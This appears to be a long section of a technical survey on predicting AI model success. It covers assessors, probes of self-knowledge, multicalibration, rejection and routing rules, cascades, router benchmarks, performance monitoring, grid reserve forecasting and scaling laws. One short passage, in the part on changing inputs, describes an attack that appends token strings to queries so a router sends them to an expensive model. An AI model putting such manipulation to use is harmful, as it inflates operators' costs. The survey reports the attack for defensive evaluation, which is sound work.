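| Signal | When it is available | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | After the answer | 0.681 | 0.782 |
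| Model's yes-or-no self-assessment | Before the answer | 0.605 | 0.703 |
| Trained predictor | Before the answer | 0.662 | 0.546 |

Nguyen recommends token probabilities as the default. Training a predictor took about two hours and $25 per model, and Nguyen found this justified only when the questions are of a known, stable kind and the prediction must come before the answer. However, token probabilities require a finished answer, so they can't replace an assessor. Of the two signals available in advance, the trained predictor was better on familiar questions and the self-assessment was better on new ones. The predictor's collapse on TriviaQA resembles the failures of other embedding-based assessors. Demand levels might have transferred better to new questions, but Nguyen didn't test them.

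### Whether a system has private knowledge of its ability

Xiao and colleagues tested whether a model predicts its own success better than another model does, as it should if it has private information about its abilities. They used two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B, and trained each on both models' records. Given only the question, Qwen predicted Llama's success with an AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.747 for Llama itself. For Qwen's success, Qwen reached 0.763 and Llama 0.732. Qwen was slightly better at predicting both models, so the models had no general advantage in predicting themselves.

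Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such tests can hide private knowledge. They compared three models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. A predictor that reads one model's internal activations can therefore predict another model's success fairly well just by predicting the first model's. When they looked only at questions where two models' results differed, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in maths. This makes sense if factual success depends on whether a model has stored the particular fact.

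*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found some self-knowledge. A model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour better than explanations from other models that had given the same answers. But the study tested predictions of what a model would do, not whether it would be right. For predicting correctness, a model's private knowledge of itself seems to give it a small advantage, which good evaluation records could outweigh.

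### Reading the start of a run

A probe that reads a model's hidden states can predict success while the model is still working, before there is an answer to check. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested this with a 2.6-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. The probe read hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only runs that hadn't stated an answer by then. It predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities.

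Question difficulty could explain much of this. On 1,164 new puzzles, token probabilities combined with simple facts about each puzzle, such as its length and the depth of the proof, reached 0.681, while the probe alone reached 0.683. The comparison somewhat favors the simple facts because they included the correct option, which nobody would know for a new question. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also found that predictors of this kind capture a lot of information about the question.

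But the probe could also tell apart attempts at the same puzzle, which no assessor can do. It rated the right attempt above the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs. A language model that read the same 48 tokens as text did about as well, so the information was largely visible in the writing. Kirin couldn't confirm the result on school maths problems or on a second version of the model.

### When an outside predictor can win

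The theorem by Gollakota and colleagues on miscalibrated groups also shows when an outside predictor can beat a system's own estimate. If a system gives a probability p for a yes-or-no outcome, the expected squared error it implies is:

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

Suppose a medical model gives each of 200 patients a 0.7 probability of having a condition, which implies a mean squared error of 0.21. The condition affects 90 of the 100 older patients and 50 of the 100 younger ones, or 140 of the 200 overall. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated on average, and its actual mean squared error is also 0.21.

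| Group | Probability given | Share with the condition | Implied squared error | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Younger patients | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

An outside predictor that knows the patients' ages can learn the values in the last column and beat the model's own estimate. If the model instead gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, its implied errors would be 0.09 and 0.25, and both would be correct. A predictor that knew only age could not improve on those estimates.

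A system is multicalibrated if its probabilities are calibrated both overall and within every group that a chosen set of simple rules can pick out. Gollakota and colleagues prove that an outside predictor can do substantially better than the system's own estimate only if multicalibration fails. Conversely, if multicalibration fails, such a predictor exists. One exception is a probability of 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whatever happens, so the error it implies is right even if the probability is badly wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) restates the result for predictions that are simply right or wrong.

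An outside predictor can do better than a system's own confidence if the system is regularly overconfident or underconfident about some recognisable kind of instance. It can also do better by using information the system never had. For example, a hospital might combine an X-ray model's output with a doctor's notes, and an assessor for one language model can use other models' results. If the system gives no estimate of the measure in question, there is no self-estimate to compare the predictor with.

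The predictors in the theorem use both the input and the system's probability. An assessor usually can't use that probability, because the system hasn't run yet. The assessor may therefore do worse than the system's own estimate, even when that estimate has flaws that a predictor with both pieces of information could correct.

The result also means an assessor's advantage can be temporary. If the assessor beats the system's own estimate using the same inputs, the differences between the two estimates point to the groups where the system is miscalibrated. The developer can use those differences to correct the system, which removes the advantage. An outside auditor who can't change the system would still need the assessor.

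Noise limits how accurate any predictor can be. Ten of the older patients don't have the condition, and if nothing in the data distinguishes them, no predictor can identify them. A predictor can still learn that the model will be wrong about one older patient in ten. What counts as noise depends on the information available. A blood test might identify some of the ten, and a verifier that reads the output may easily spot errors that an assessor couldn't have predicted.

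### How independent an assessor is

An assessor can be independent of the subject system in two ways. An auditor, a regulator or one of the developer's rivals can build and control it without the developer, and its mistakes can be unrelated to the subject's. The first doesn't guarantee the second, because many assessors use a language model to read or rate the instance, and that model may have learned from much of the same text as the subject.

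There is good evidence that language models share blind spots. When Kaddour and colleagues compared the predictions the three models made before the coding runs, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Agreement between samples from a single model is even weaker evidence of correctness because, as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out, the samples have the same knowledge and the same assumptions from the prompt.

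However, an assessor learns from graded results, so it doesn't need the right answer to predict a failure. Suppose the subject and the assessor's underlying model both learned an outdated tax threshold. An untrained verifier built on that model would approve the subject's wrong answers. But if people had graded earlier answers against the current tax code, the records would show repeated failures on questions about the threshold, and an assessor trained on them could predict another failure without having the new figure. A verifier trained on the same records could do this too, so the protection comes from the records rather than from predicting in advance.

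Weaknesses that language models share can help an assessor. Pedapati and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* that confidence models built for one language model also worked for others on the same dataset. This is useful when a new system has few records of its own.

The protection fails if the grader makes the same mistake. If a language model relies on the outdated threshold and grades without a reference answer, it would record the wrong answers as successes, and the assessor would learn to predict success on similar questions. The protection also fails if the records contain no similar questions. An auditor therefore needs independent grading at least as much as an independent model, and should check the assessor separately on questions that both the subject and the assessor's underlying model get wrong.

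## Rejecting inputs and routing them between systems

A prediction made before a run lets an operator choose what to do with an input. The operator can decline to run the system, which is anticipatory rejection, or use a router, a component that decides which of several systems gets the input. These are the same decision with different options, so one rule covers both. For each option, the operator computes

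p × (value of success) − (1 − p) × (cost of failure) − (running cost)

and takes the option with the largest result. Here p is the predicted probability that the option will succeed on this input. The running cost can include waiting time as well as money. A human can be one of the options, and so can giving no answer, which is worth 0 if nobody loses anything by it.

Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure is worth −2. A small model costs 0.01 to run and a large one costs 0.20. Passing the input to a human is worth 0.40, after subtracting the human's pay and the losses from occasional mistakes.

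| Input | Chance of success, small / large | Small model | Large model | Human | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 / 0.995 | 0.96 | 0.785 | 0.40 | Small model |
| 2 | 0.90 / 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.40 | Large model |
| 3 | 0.50 / 0.75 | −0.51 | 0.05 | 0.40 | Human |

With these values, the result for a model is 3p − 2 minus its running cost. The large model costs 0.19 more than the small one, so it is worth using only if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.19 / 3, or about 6.3 percentage points. On input 2, the large model raises the chance by 7 points, so its result is only 0.02 higher. If no human were available for input 3, using the large model would still be slightly better than giving no answer.

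The best option depends on both the predictions and how much harm a wrong answer does. If wrong answers did no harm, the small model would get input 2 (0.89 against 0.77) and the large model would get input 3 (0.55 against the human's 0.40). The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, whereas an accuracy-rejection curve needs only a ranking. If the small model's real chance of being right on input 2 were 0.60 instead of the predicted 0.90, using it would be worth −0.21.

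Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, prove that the best way to spend a fixed budget is to pick the model with the highest predicted quality minus a weight times its predicted cost. The rule above has this form, with a weight of 1 / (value of success + cost of failure), or 1/3 in the example. An operator who can't put a price on answers can instead adjust the weight until total spending matches the budget. The proof takes the predictions as given, so inaccurate predictions still lead to poor choices.

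The values also depend on who sets them. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes an analysis of a provider that pays for the runs and a user who needs the answers. When ranking the models by the provider's costs gives a different order from ranking them by the user's needs, the best routing policy for the provider differs from the best one for the user.

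### Rejecting data-wrangling prompts

*Reject Before You Run* by Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) was the first test of anticipatory rejection with language models. It used data wrangling tasks, which involve converting messy data into a standard format, such as rewriting a column of dates typed in different styles. The models are now obsolete, but few later studies report so directly what an operator gains and loses by rejecting inputs.

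Zhou and colleagues used results from four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters) and 22 models from Google's BIG-G family (2 million to 128 billion). The results covered 119 data-wrangling tasks involving dates, emails, names, phone numbers and similar data. Each prompt included up to ten worked examples for GPT-3 and up to three for BIG-G. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the target text exactly. The researchers had about 194,000 training records and 38,000 test records.

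Their assessor was a random forest of 100 decision trees. It received a description of the model, including its size, and 54 yes-or-no features for each piece of text in the prompt, such as whether the text contains digits. A prediction takes about 1,450 simple comparisons, a negligible amount of work next to running a model with billions of parameters. (Pacchiardi and colleagues later described the study as using smaller language models to predict larger ones, but the assessor was not a language model.)

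On the GPT-3 results, the assessor's AUROC was 0.916. The probability GPT-3 gave to its own output had an AUROC of 0.929 but was available only after the run. The Brier scores were 0.135 for the assessor and 0.110 for GPT-3's own probabilities. Most of that gap came from poor calibration, which the researchers thought a later correction could reduce. The prompts contained anywhere from zero to ten examples, and this mix probably raised the AUROC because GPT-3 did much better with more examples.

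Zhou and colleagues then rejected every GPT-3 input with a predicted chance of success below 1%:

| | GPT-3 was wrong | GPT-3 was right |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 5,114 | 226 |
| Accepted | 6,004 | 13,481 |

The rule removed 46% of the failures and lost 226 correct answers. Accuracy rose from 55% on all inputs to 69% on those that remained. The four counts add up to 24,825, although the paper gives the test set size as 24,604. The difference is too small to affect these conclusions.

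Of the 5,340 rejected inputs, 226 (about 4%) would have succeeded. If the predictions had been accurate, fewer than 1% would have, or at most 53. The assessor's lowest predictions were therefore too low. With accurate predictions, a 1% cut-off is right if wrong answers do no harm and a run costs 1% of the value of a correct answer. Here, under those conditions, rejecting the inputs would save running costs equal to the value of 53 correct answers but lose 226 correct answers, so the operator would do better to run every input.

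Rejecting these inputs is worthwhile if a run costs more than about 4% of the value of a correct answer, or if wrong answers do even modest harm. If each wrong answer costs 0.05, avoiding 5,114 of them saves another 256, which is enough to make rejection worthwhile. The researchers estimate that it saves about 21.7% of the computing, the same as the share of inputs rejected. The true saving is probably lower, since failures were more common with small models and short prompts, which use less computing.

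### Routers and cascades

An operator with several systems can send a rejected input to another one. The most direct way to build a router is to use assessors to predict each system's score, then apply the decision rule to compare them. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that many routers choose a system directly, without predicting scores. RouteLLM, for example, learns from people's votes between pairs of answers and predicts whether a strong model's answer will beat a weak model's.

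Choosing directly is simpler, but it discards information. If a router outputs only that the large model is better on input 3, the operator can't see that the large model will fail a quarter of the time and that a human would be a better choice. The router may also have been trained for particular prices, whereas with predicted scores the operator can change a model's price or the penalty for a failure without retraining. The argument for choosing directly is that only the difference between the models matters, so developers can train a predictor on that alone. Moslem and Kelleher describe a translation router, RouteLMT, whose developers found that the large model's improvement over the small one was the best signal to predict.

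A router of either kind chooses once, before any system runs. A cascade runs a cheap model first, checks its answer, and calls a more expensive model only if the answer looks bad. A verifier, rather than an assessor, does this check. FrugalGPT, an influential cascade, scores each answer with a small language model and moves to the next model if the score is below a threshold.

A cascade can do better than a router on input 2. Suppose the checker catches every wrong answer from the small model and costs nothing. The large model then runs 10% of the time, so the average running cost is 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.03. If the large model solves 70% of the inputs passed to it, the overall success rate is 0.97, the same as using the large model every time. The result is 0.88, compared with 0.71 for the large model alone. A checker that misses half the errors lowers the result to 0.785, and one that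 approves everything lowers it to 0.69, the same as the small model alone.

The disadvantage is that hard inputs take longer and cost more, because both models run. A cascade is also unsuitable when running the small model could do harm. Dekoninck and colleagues combine routing and cascading in a method called cascade routing. It starts with whichever model looks best for the input, and after each answer it can stop or run any other model. Each answer also improves later predictions, since a long, uncertain answer can be a sign that the question is hard for the next model too. They report improvements of up to 8% on the routing benchmark RouterBench and 14% on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. They conclude that accurate quality estimates, before or after a run, matter most for both routing and cascading.

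### What routers achieve

Hybrid LLM (2024) chose between a small and a large model by predicting how hard each query was. According to Moslem and Kelleher, it could send 20% of queries to Llama-2-13B instead of GPT-3.5-turbo while lowering quality by at most 1%, but sending 40% lowered it by about 4%. RouterBench (2024) made such methods easier to compare by publishing the answers of eleven models.

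In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared routers on newer models. They ran 13 large models on ten datasets, trained the routers on 70% of the questions, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over five random splits. Hybrid LLM, FrugalGPT and RouteLLM each chose between GPT-5 and the much cheaper Qwen3-235B. Avengers-Pro could choose from all 13 models. It groups similar questions into 64 clusters and gives each cluster the model with the best past combination of accuracy and cost.

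The last column of the table is a baseline calculated from their results. It shows the accuracy of choosing between Qwen3-235B and GPT-5 at random, in whatever proportion gives the same total cost.

| System | Accuracy | Cost | Random mix at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B alone | 55.7% | $6.93 | – |
| GPT-5 alone | 66.0% | $125.60 | – |
| Hybrid LLM | 57.6% | $18.65 | 56.7% |
| FrugalGPT (cascade) | 59.7% | $59.15 | 60.2% |
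| RouteLLM | 67.7% | $111.26 | 64.7% |
| Avengers-Pro, cheaper setting | 66.2% | $87.34 | 62.7% |
| Avengers-Pro, more accurate setting | 68.6% | $123.62 | 65.8% |
| Perfect choice in hindsight | 85.7% | $23.04 | – |

(The paper labels these costs as dollars per million tokens, but the corresponding figures for the whole benchmark add up to its API bill, so they appear to be plain dollars.)

The best router was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5, a relative gain of about 4%. Li and colleagues also report that Avengers-Pro could match GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. That saving comes from the best of 101 settings, apparently chosen using the test results, so it is probably slightly overstated. Hybrid LLM barely beat random mixing, and the FrugalGPT cascade did slightly worse, though a different threshold might have helped it. OpenRouter, a commercial router that used its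 own pool of models, scored 49.7% on the nine datasets it could run, compared with about 65.6% for GPT-5.

Much of the gain came from recognising the type of question. RouteLLM's accuracy was within about half a point of GPT-5's on eight of the ten datasets. It did better than GPT-5 on the other two, which contain short factual questions and open-ended instructions, and Qwen3-235B also beat GPT-5 on both. An operator could get some of this benefit from a fixed rule for each type of question, without making predictions about individual questions.

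*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions covering areas such as coding, maths, office work and tool use. Its main baseline chose at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, in the proportion that matched each router's cost. The routers scored 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points below this baseline in all 14 settings, and 13 of the deficits were statistically significant.

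The comparison is demanding, because the researchers apparently chose the pair knowing how 26 models had performed. But no router beat the baseline even when they limited it to models that each router could use. The researchers, who work for a company called Fastino Labs, also built their own router, which they don't present as an improvement in accuracy. It scored 0.2 to 0.7 points below random mixing, within the margin of error.

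A router had little to gain from the two models in the baseline. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less. In the worked example, the large model had to raise the chance of success by 6.3 points to be worth its price. When an expensive model is only 1.6 points better on average, a router can justify using it only by finding the minority of questions where its advantage is much larger. Wang and colleagues found that adding more models hardly helps. Even with a router given the true difficulty of every question, a pool of two models came within one point of the best larger pool.

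### Choosing between similar models

Rejection depends on whether one system is likely to succeed, while routing depends on the difference between systems. An assessor can therefore be good for rejection but poor for routing. Suppose two models have success chances of 0.95 and 0.97 on easy questions and 0.22 and 0.20 on hard ones. An assessor that recognises hard questions will have a high AUROC for both models, but it will barely help to choose between them, because difficulty affects both almost equally.

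A prediction error of 0.05 rarely matters when an operator rejects a question with a 0.20 chance of success and accepts one with a 0.95 chance, but it can easily reverse a comparison between 0.95 and 0.97. In the worked example, the large model leads by 0.02 on input 2, so raising the small model's predicted chance from 0.90 to 0.91 would change the choice. Each such mistake does little harm, but if most comparisons are this close, the router's choices become mostly random and the benefit of routing disappears.

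When a router picks the highest of many predictions, it also tends to pick the one with the largest error in the model's favour. Suppose ten models each have a 0.80 chance of success and cost 0.01, and the assessors' errors are independent and typically about 0.05. The highest of the ten predictions will average about 0.88. The router's estimate of the result is then about 0.63, so it sends the question to that model instead of the human, but the true result is 0.39, slightly worse than the human's 0.40.

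Moslem and Kelleher describe a related pattern that Lai and Ye documented in 2026 and called routing collapse. As the budget rises, routers that predict a score for each model increasingly choose the most expensive one, even when a cheaper model would be enough. Lai and Ye attribute this to a mismatch between how the router is trained and how it is used: it learns to predict scores accurately on average, but it must choose between nearly tied models, and small errors can change which one it ranks higher.

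In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks to measure how well routers make these comparisons. The five best methods were on average within 0.22 percentage points of one another, but the best results were 10.6 to 29.4 points below what perfect choices in hindsight would have achieved. One of the best methods simply finds similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them.

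Lu and colleagues also looked at pairs of models where one answered a question correctly and the other didn't. On their own benchmark of nine models, the best of these routers gave the successful model the higher prediction in only about 67% of pairs, and the figures on the other four benchmarks ranged from about 68% to 89%. The routers mostly learned which models are good overall. They chose the strongest models about as often on questions that few models could answer as on the rest, although the models that succeeded on those questions were much more varied. Those questions made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between the routers and a perfect choice of model.

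Some of that gap may be luck, since a perfect choice in hindsight counts as correct whenever any model happens to be right. Lu and colleagues tested this by running the models ten times and counting a question as solved only if most attempts were right. About 93% of the gap remained, so random variation between runs explains little of it. Training on about 300,000 questions instead of 23,000, with a larger text encoder and full fine-tuning, raised accuracy by an average of only 1.24 points and left the routers about 13 points below the perfect choice. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers the start of each model's answer, but the operator would then have to start several models for every question.

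### Which questions deserve the expensive model

It seems natural to send the hardest questions to the strongest model, but this isn't always the best use of money. Wang and colleagues explain why by applying the logistic function σ to ability minus difficulty, as in the ability profiles of the general scales study. For a strong model with ability a₁ and a weak one with ability a₂, the strong model's advantage on a question of difficulty d is:

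σ(a₁ − d) − σ(a₂ − d)

If two models have abilities of 3 and 1, the stronger one's chance of success is 46 percentage points higher at a difficulty of 2, halfway between their abilities. The gap shrinks to about 4 points at a difficulty of 6, where both models nearly always fail, and at −2, where both nearly always succeed. In tests where an expensive model answered a fifth of the questions and a cheap one answered the rest, overall accuracy was 6.3 points higher when the expensive model got the second-hardest fifth than when it got the hardest.

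Wang and colleagues regard this as a flaw in how researchers evaluate routers. They argue that users would want the stronger model to attempt a very hard question even if it will probably fail, and they propose scoring routers partly on how often they send hard questions to that model. They accept that others may reject this judgement. Under the decision rule, however, a 5% chance of success is rarely worth paying for, particularly if a wrong answer does harm. Such a question should go to a human or get no answer, but a router that can only choose between two models doesn't have either option.

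Answer length creates a similar problem. Because providers charge for each token, a router can save money by using the expensive model mainly for questions with short answers, even though these tend to be easier. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in five of the 14 commercial settings. They propose charging every answer at the model's average price when evaluating a router. This makes sense when measuring how well a router recognises difficulty, but an operator who pays by the token should use the real price.

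### When models, prices or inputs change

A router's choices become outdated when a provider replaces a model in its pool. Suppose an update raises the small model's chance on input 2 from 0.90 to 0.95. The small model is now worth 0.84, but the router will still send the input to the large one, which is worth 0.71. The opposite change is more dangerous. If the update lowers the small model's chance on input 1 from 0.99 to 0.80, the router will keep using the small model, which is now worth 0.39, when the large one is worth 0.785.

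When one model changes, a developer whose router has a separate assessor for each model only needs new results for that model. A router that chooses directly between fixed models usually needs retraining. Moslem and Kelleher list several designs that avoid retraining. One of them, ICL-Router, profiles a new model by its results on a representative set of questions, much like the generic assessor of Pacchiardi and colleagues. Such methods matter because models change quickly. Wang and colleagues, for example, began with 20 models in early June 2026 and added six newly released ones by mid-August.

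Routers can also do much worse on new kinds of question. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), a trained router picked the right level of model for 78.7% of familiar questions, but only 39.2% of questions from a medical exam. Even on familiar questions, it did little better than choosing the most common level every time. It relied mainly on the length of the question. It sent 621 hard questions to a model that was too weak, which is the more harmful mistake, and only one easy question to a model that was stronger than necessary.

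Users can also change their inputs on purpose. Moslem and Kelleher describe attacks that add a short string of tokens to a query so that the router sends it to the expensive model, which raises the operator's costs without making the answers worse. An operator can limit the damage from any of these changes by sending a small random sample of inputs to every model and comparing the results with the predictions.

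### Choosing a team instead of a model

The same decision arises when an operator has one model and several ways to use it. Yang and colleagues, who found that gpt-oss-120b could predict its own success on maths problems fairly well, also tested whether that helps to choose between four set-ups. All four used the same model. These are the results on 423 test problems:

| Set-up | Problems solved | Average tokens |
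|---|---|---|
| One direct attempt | 56.3% | 18,200 |
| Repeated self-correction | 78.5% | 47,600 |
| Planner, executor and reviewer | 84.9% | 401,900 |
| Deliberation among several agents | 88.9% | 622,100 |
| Cheapest successful set-up in hindsight | 92.4% | 101,100 |

The last row shows that an operator with perfect predictions could solve more problems than by using deliberation on every problem, with about a sixth of the tokens. A simple rule based on the model's confidence did much worse. The rule used one attempt if the model, before answering, estimated its chance of success at 70% or more, and self-correction otherwise. It solved 78.0% of the problems with an average of 45,000 tokens, while self-correction on every problem solved 78.5% with 47,600. The rule therefore saved only about 5% of the tokens, and the half-point difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error.

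Deciding when to use one of the expensive teams was harder still. Yang and colleagues used the model's confidence after a direct attempt to look for the 4.2% of the 4,181 problems that only deliberation solved. Average precision, which is roughly the share of selected problems that belong to the target group, averaged over different cut-offs, was 0.10, compared with 0.04 for guessing. For problems that needed the planner, executor and reviewer because both cheaper set-ups failed, it was 0.17, compared with 0.09 for guessing. Low confidence indicates that one attempt will probably fail, but it doesn't indicate whether a team costing 20 or 30 times as much will succeed.

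## Monitoring and forecasting performance

Rejection and routing use an assessor's predictions one input at a time. Averaged over many inputs, the same predictions give a forecast of the subject system's success rate. Suppose a language model answers 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, and its assessor predicts exactly those probabilities. If 80% of the questions are easy, the forecast is:

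0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.88

If users start asking easy and hard questions equally often, it falls:

0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.775

The operator can see this drop as soon as the new questions arrive, before anyone grades an answer. An operator who needs at least 85% accuracy can set an alarm to go off when hard questions exceed about 29% of the total.

The average prediction also varies less by chance than the accuracy measured on a graded sample. Across samples of 100 questions drawn from the original mix, the share of correct answers typically varies by about 3 percentage points. The average prediction varies by 1.4, because it depends only on how many of the 100 questions are hard.

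A buyer can use the same calculation to choose between systems. Suppose a second model answers 85% of both kinds of question correctly. It scores lower than the first model on a benchmark with the 80/20 mix (85% against 88%), but higher for a customer whose questions are half hard (85% against 77.5%).

### When the forecast goes wrong

The forecast fails if the system changes. If an update lowers the model's success on hard questions from 60% to 40%, its accuracy on the 80/20 mix drops to 84%, but the assessor still predicts 88%.

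A provider may not announce such an update. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a way to detect when a provider has replaced the model behind its interface. Item response theory, which comes from exam design, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The paper applies it to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's full score, which suggests that an operator could repeat such checks often.

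The assessor also fails if the task changes while the inputs look the same. After a change in tax law, users may ask the same questions as before, but some of the model's old answers are now wrong. The assessor will keep predicting success on those questions until someone grades answers against the new law.

Errors in the assessor's predictions matter less if they are unrelated to one another. If each prediction is off by about 0.10 in a random direction, the average over 1,000 questions is off by only about 0.003. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out, and they can be hard to notice. Suppose the assessor predicts 0.91 for easy questions and 0.76 for hard ones. When 80% of the questions are easy and 20% are hard, its forecast is 88%, which is exactly right. When the split is 50/50, it forecasts 83.5%, but the true figure is 77.5%. An assessor that always predicts 0.88 would forecast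 88% for both mixes.

An assessor used for monitoring must be calibrated separately for each kind of input whose share might change. Calibration is hardest for unfamiliar inputs. In the general scales study, for example, the demand-based assessors' calibration error more than tripled on new benchmarks.

Grading a small random sample of answers can reveal all of these problems. If the assessor predicted 88% for 100 answers and only 80 were right, the operator can lower the whole forecast by 8 points. But this correction has a margin of error of about 6 points, and detecting a bias of 2 points takes about 800 graded answers. Predictions can therefore give an early warning that the inputs have changed, but it takes longer to find out through grading whether the predictions are still accurate.

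### Predicting the errors of energy forecasts

Electricity grid operators already use predictions in their daily work of how wrong their forecasts will be. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so operators pay for reserves, such as power stations on standby, in case the forecasts of demand, wind or sunshine are wrong. Operators traditionally set the amount of reserve once a year, but the risk changes from day to day. Wind power can fall far short of the forecast when strong wind is predicted, but hardly at all when almost no wind is predicted.

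*Dynamic dimensioning approach for operating reserves* (De Vos, Stevens and colleagues, 2019) tested a daily method of setting power reserves for Elia, the Belgian grid operator. For each period of the next day, a model finds past periods with similar forecasts of wind, sunshine, demand and temperature. It uses the imbalances between supply and demand in those periods to estimate how large the next imbalance might be. The method then adds the risk, estimated by simulation, that a power station or cable suddenly fails, and sets the reserve high enough to cover the combined imbalance 99.9% of the time. A prediction of the average error would not be enough, because Elia needs to know about rare large errors.

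The researchers trained the models on data from 2015 and the first half of 2016 and tested them on the following twelve months. They first scaled the data up to the wind and solar capacity expected in 2020. One version sorted past periods into clusters, and the other looked for the nearest matches to each new period. These are the results of the clustering version for upward reserve, which covers shortages of power:

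| Periods | Fixed reserve | Time covered | Daily reserve | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth | 1,417 MW | 99.86% | 1,457 MW | 99.89% |
| Safest fifth | 1,417 MW | 99.96% | 1,304 MW | 99.91% |

Over the year, the daily reserve averaged 1,365 MW with clustering and 1,353 MW with nearest matches, about 4% and 5% less than the fixed reserve. Part of this reduction came from no longer exceeding the coverage target, since the fixed reserve was sufficient 99.93% of the time, compared with 99.90% for clustering and 99.89% for nearest matches.

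The improvement in safety was small. In the riskiest fifth of a year, about 1,750 hours, the fixed reserve left 2.5 hours uncovered and the clustering version left 1.9. In its own riskiest fifth, the nearest-match version did no better than the fixed reserve. The gap was wider when De Vos and colleagues set a lower reliability target, such as 99%, and left out equipment failures.

Better predictions of forecast errors couldn't reduce the reserve much further, because Belgium's largest risk was the sudden loss of a nuclear unit of about 1,000 MW, which can happen in any weather. In a scenario for 2027 without nuclear power, the average reduction grew to 98 MW with clustering and 124 MW with nearest matches. For 2020, the researchers estimated that the tool would save €2.5 million to €3.0 million a year and cost up to €1.1 million.

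Elia adopted the approach. Elia's *Study on the daily prediction of non-contracted balancing energy bids* (2021) states that the company was already sizing its total and manually activated reserves every day based on the expected risks. Elia (2024) gives October 2024 as the start date for daily sizing of automatic reserves. N-SIDE, which developed the tool, says on its page *Dimensioning of balancing capacity* that the tool is in operation and makes predictions for each hour of the next day.

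Other operators have developed similar methods. The American operator MISO uses machine learning to forecast uncertainty and set its reserve requirements, according to *Dynamic reserve* (2026). In Britain, NESO designed a model that predicts forecast errors from data such as temperature, wind forecasts and the mix of power stations. Early results in NESO's *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs* show an average reduction of 300 MW per settlement period, the interval used to settle market accounts.

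Elia's model resembles an assessor but is not strictly one, because it predicts the imbalance of the whole grid. That imbalance combines the errors of many companies' forecasts, after the companies have corrected some of them. The British design is closer to an assessor because it predicts the forecast errors themselves.

These cases also show why errors are harder to add up than success rates. If 100 wind farms each have a typical forecast error of 10 MW and the errors are independent, the typical error in their total is 100 MW. If all the forecasts miss the same storm, the total error is 1,000 MW. The French operator RTE combines separate error distributions for wind, solar, conventional power stations and demand. According to *Dynamic sizing of required balancing capacities* (2023), RTE's method assumes that these errors are independent, so the reserve could be too small when they aren't.

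Predictions don't have to be very accurate to be useful. *Dynamic Dimensioning of Frequency Containment Reserves* (2024) simulated a method that adjusts the Nordic grid's reserves to the volatility expected each hour. This method did better than a fixed reserve until errors in the volatility estimates reached about 25% to 30%.

### Forecasts for systems that don't exist yet

A developer planning a larger language model may want to know how well it will perform before paying to train it. The usual method is a scaling law, a curve that relates average performance to the size of the model or the computing power used to train it. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) fitted S-shaped curves to results from 36 model sizes. The curves predicted average benchmark scores for models trained with up to ten times more computing power, with a mean error of 6 percentage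 points. Performance on individual tasks was harder to predict. The error was below 10% for more than half of the tasks, but much larger for some.

In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) predicted BIG-bench results from details of each experiment, such as the model family, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. Their predictor explained more than 95% of the variation in the results. However, they split the records into training and test sets at random, so the predictor had probably seen other results for the same tasks and models, which makes this test easier than forecasting how a new generation of models will perform.

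Schellaert, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws*, argue that averages discard too much information. Suppose a benchmark has two equally large groups of questions. Across seven model sizes, accuracy rises in equal steps from 30% to 90% on the first group and from 5% to 35% on the second. The average rises by 7.5 points per step and reaches 62.5%. A straight line through the averages predicts 85% for a model three steps larger. But accuracy on the first group can't exceed 100%, and accuracy on the second will reach 50% if its trend continues, so the average will be at most 75%.

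An alternative to fitting a curve to systems' average scores is to train an assessor on records from existing systems, with features such as size and training method as the description π. The developer then enters the description of a planned system, uses the assessor to predict its score on every instance in a benchmark, and averages the predictions. In an artificial test with ten systems and 1,000 instances, a small neural network trained on the seven smallest systems correctly predicted the performance of the other three, while a curve fitted to the average scores did not.

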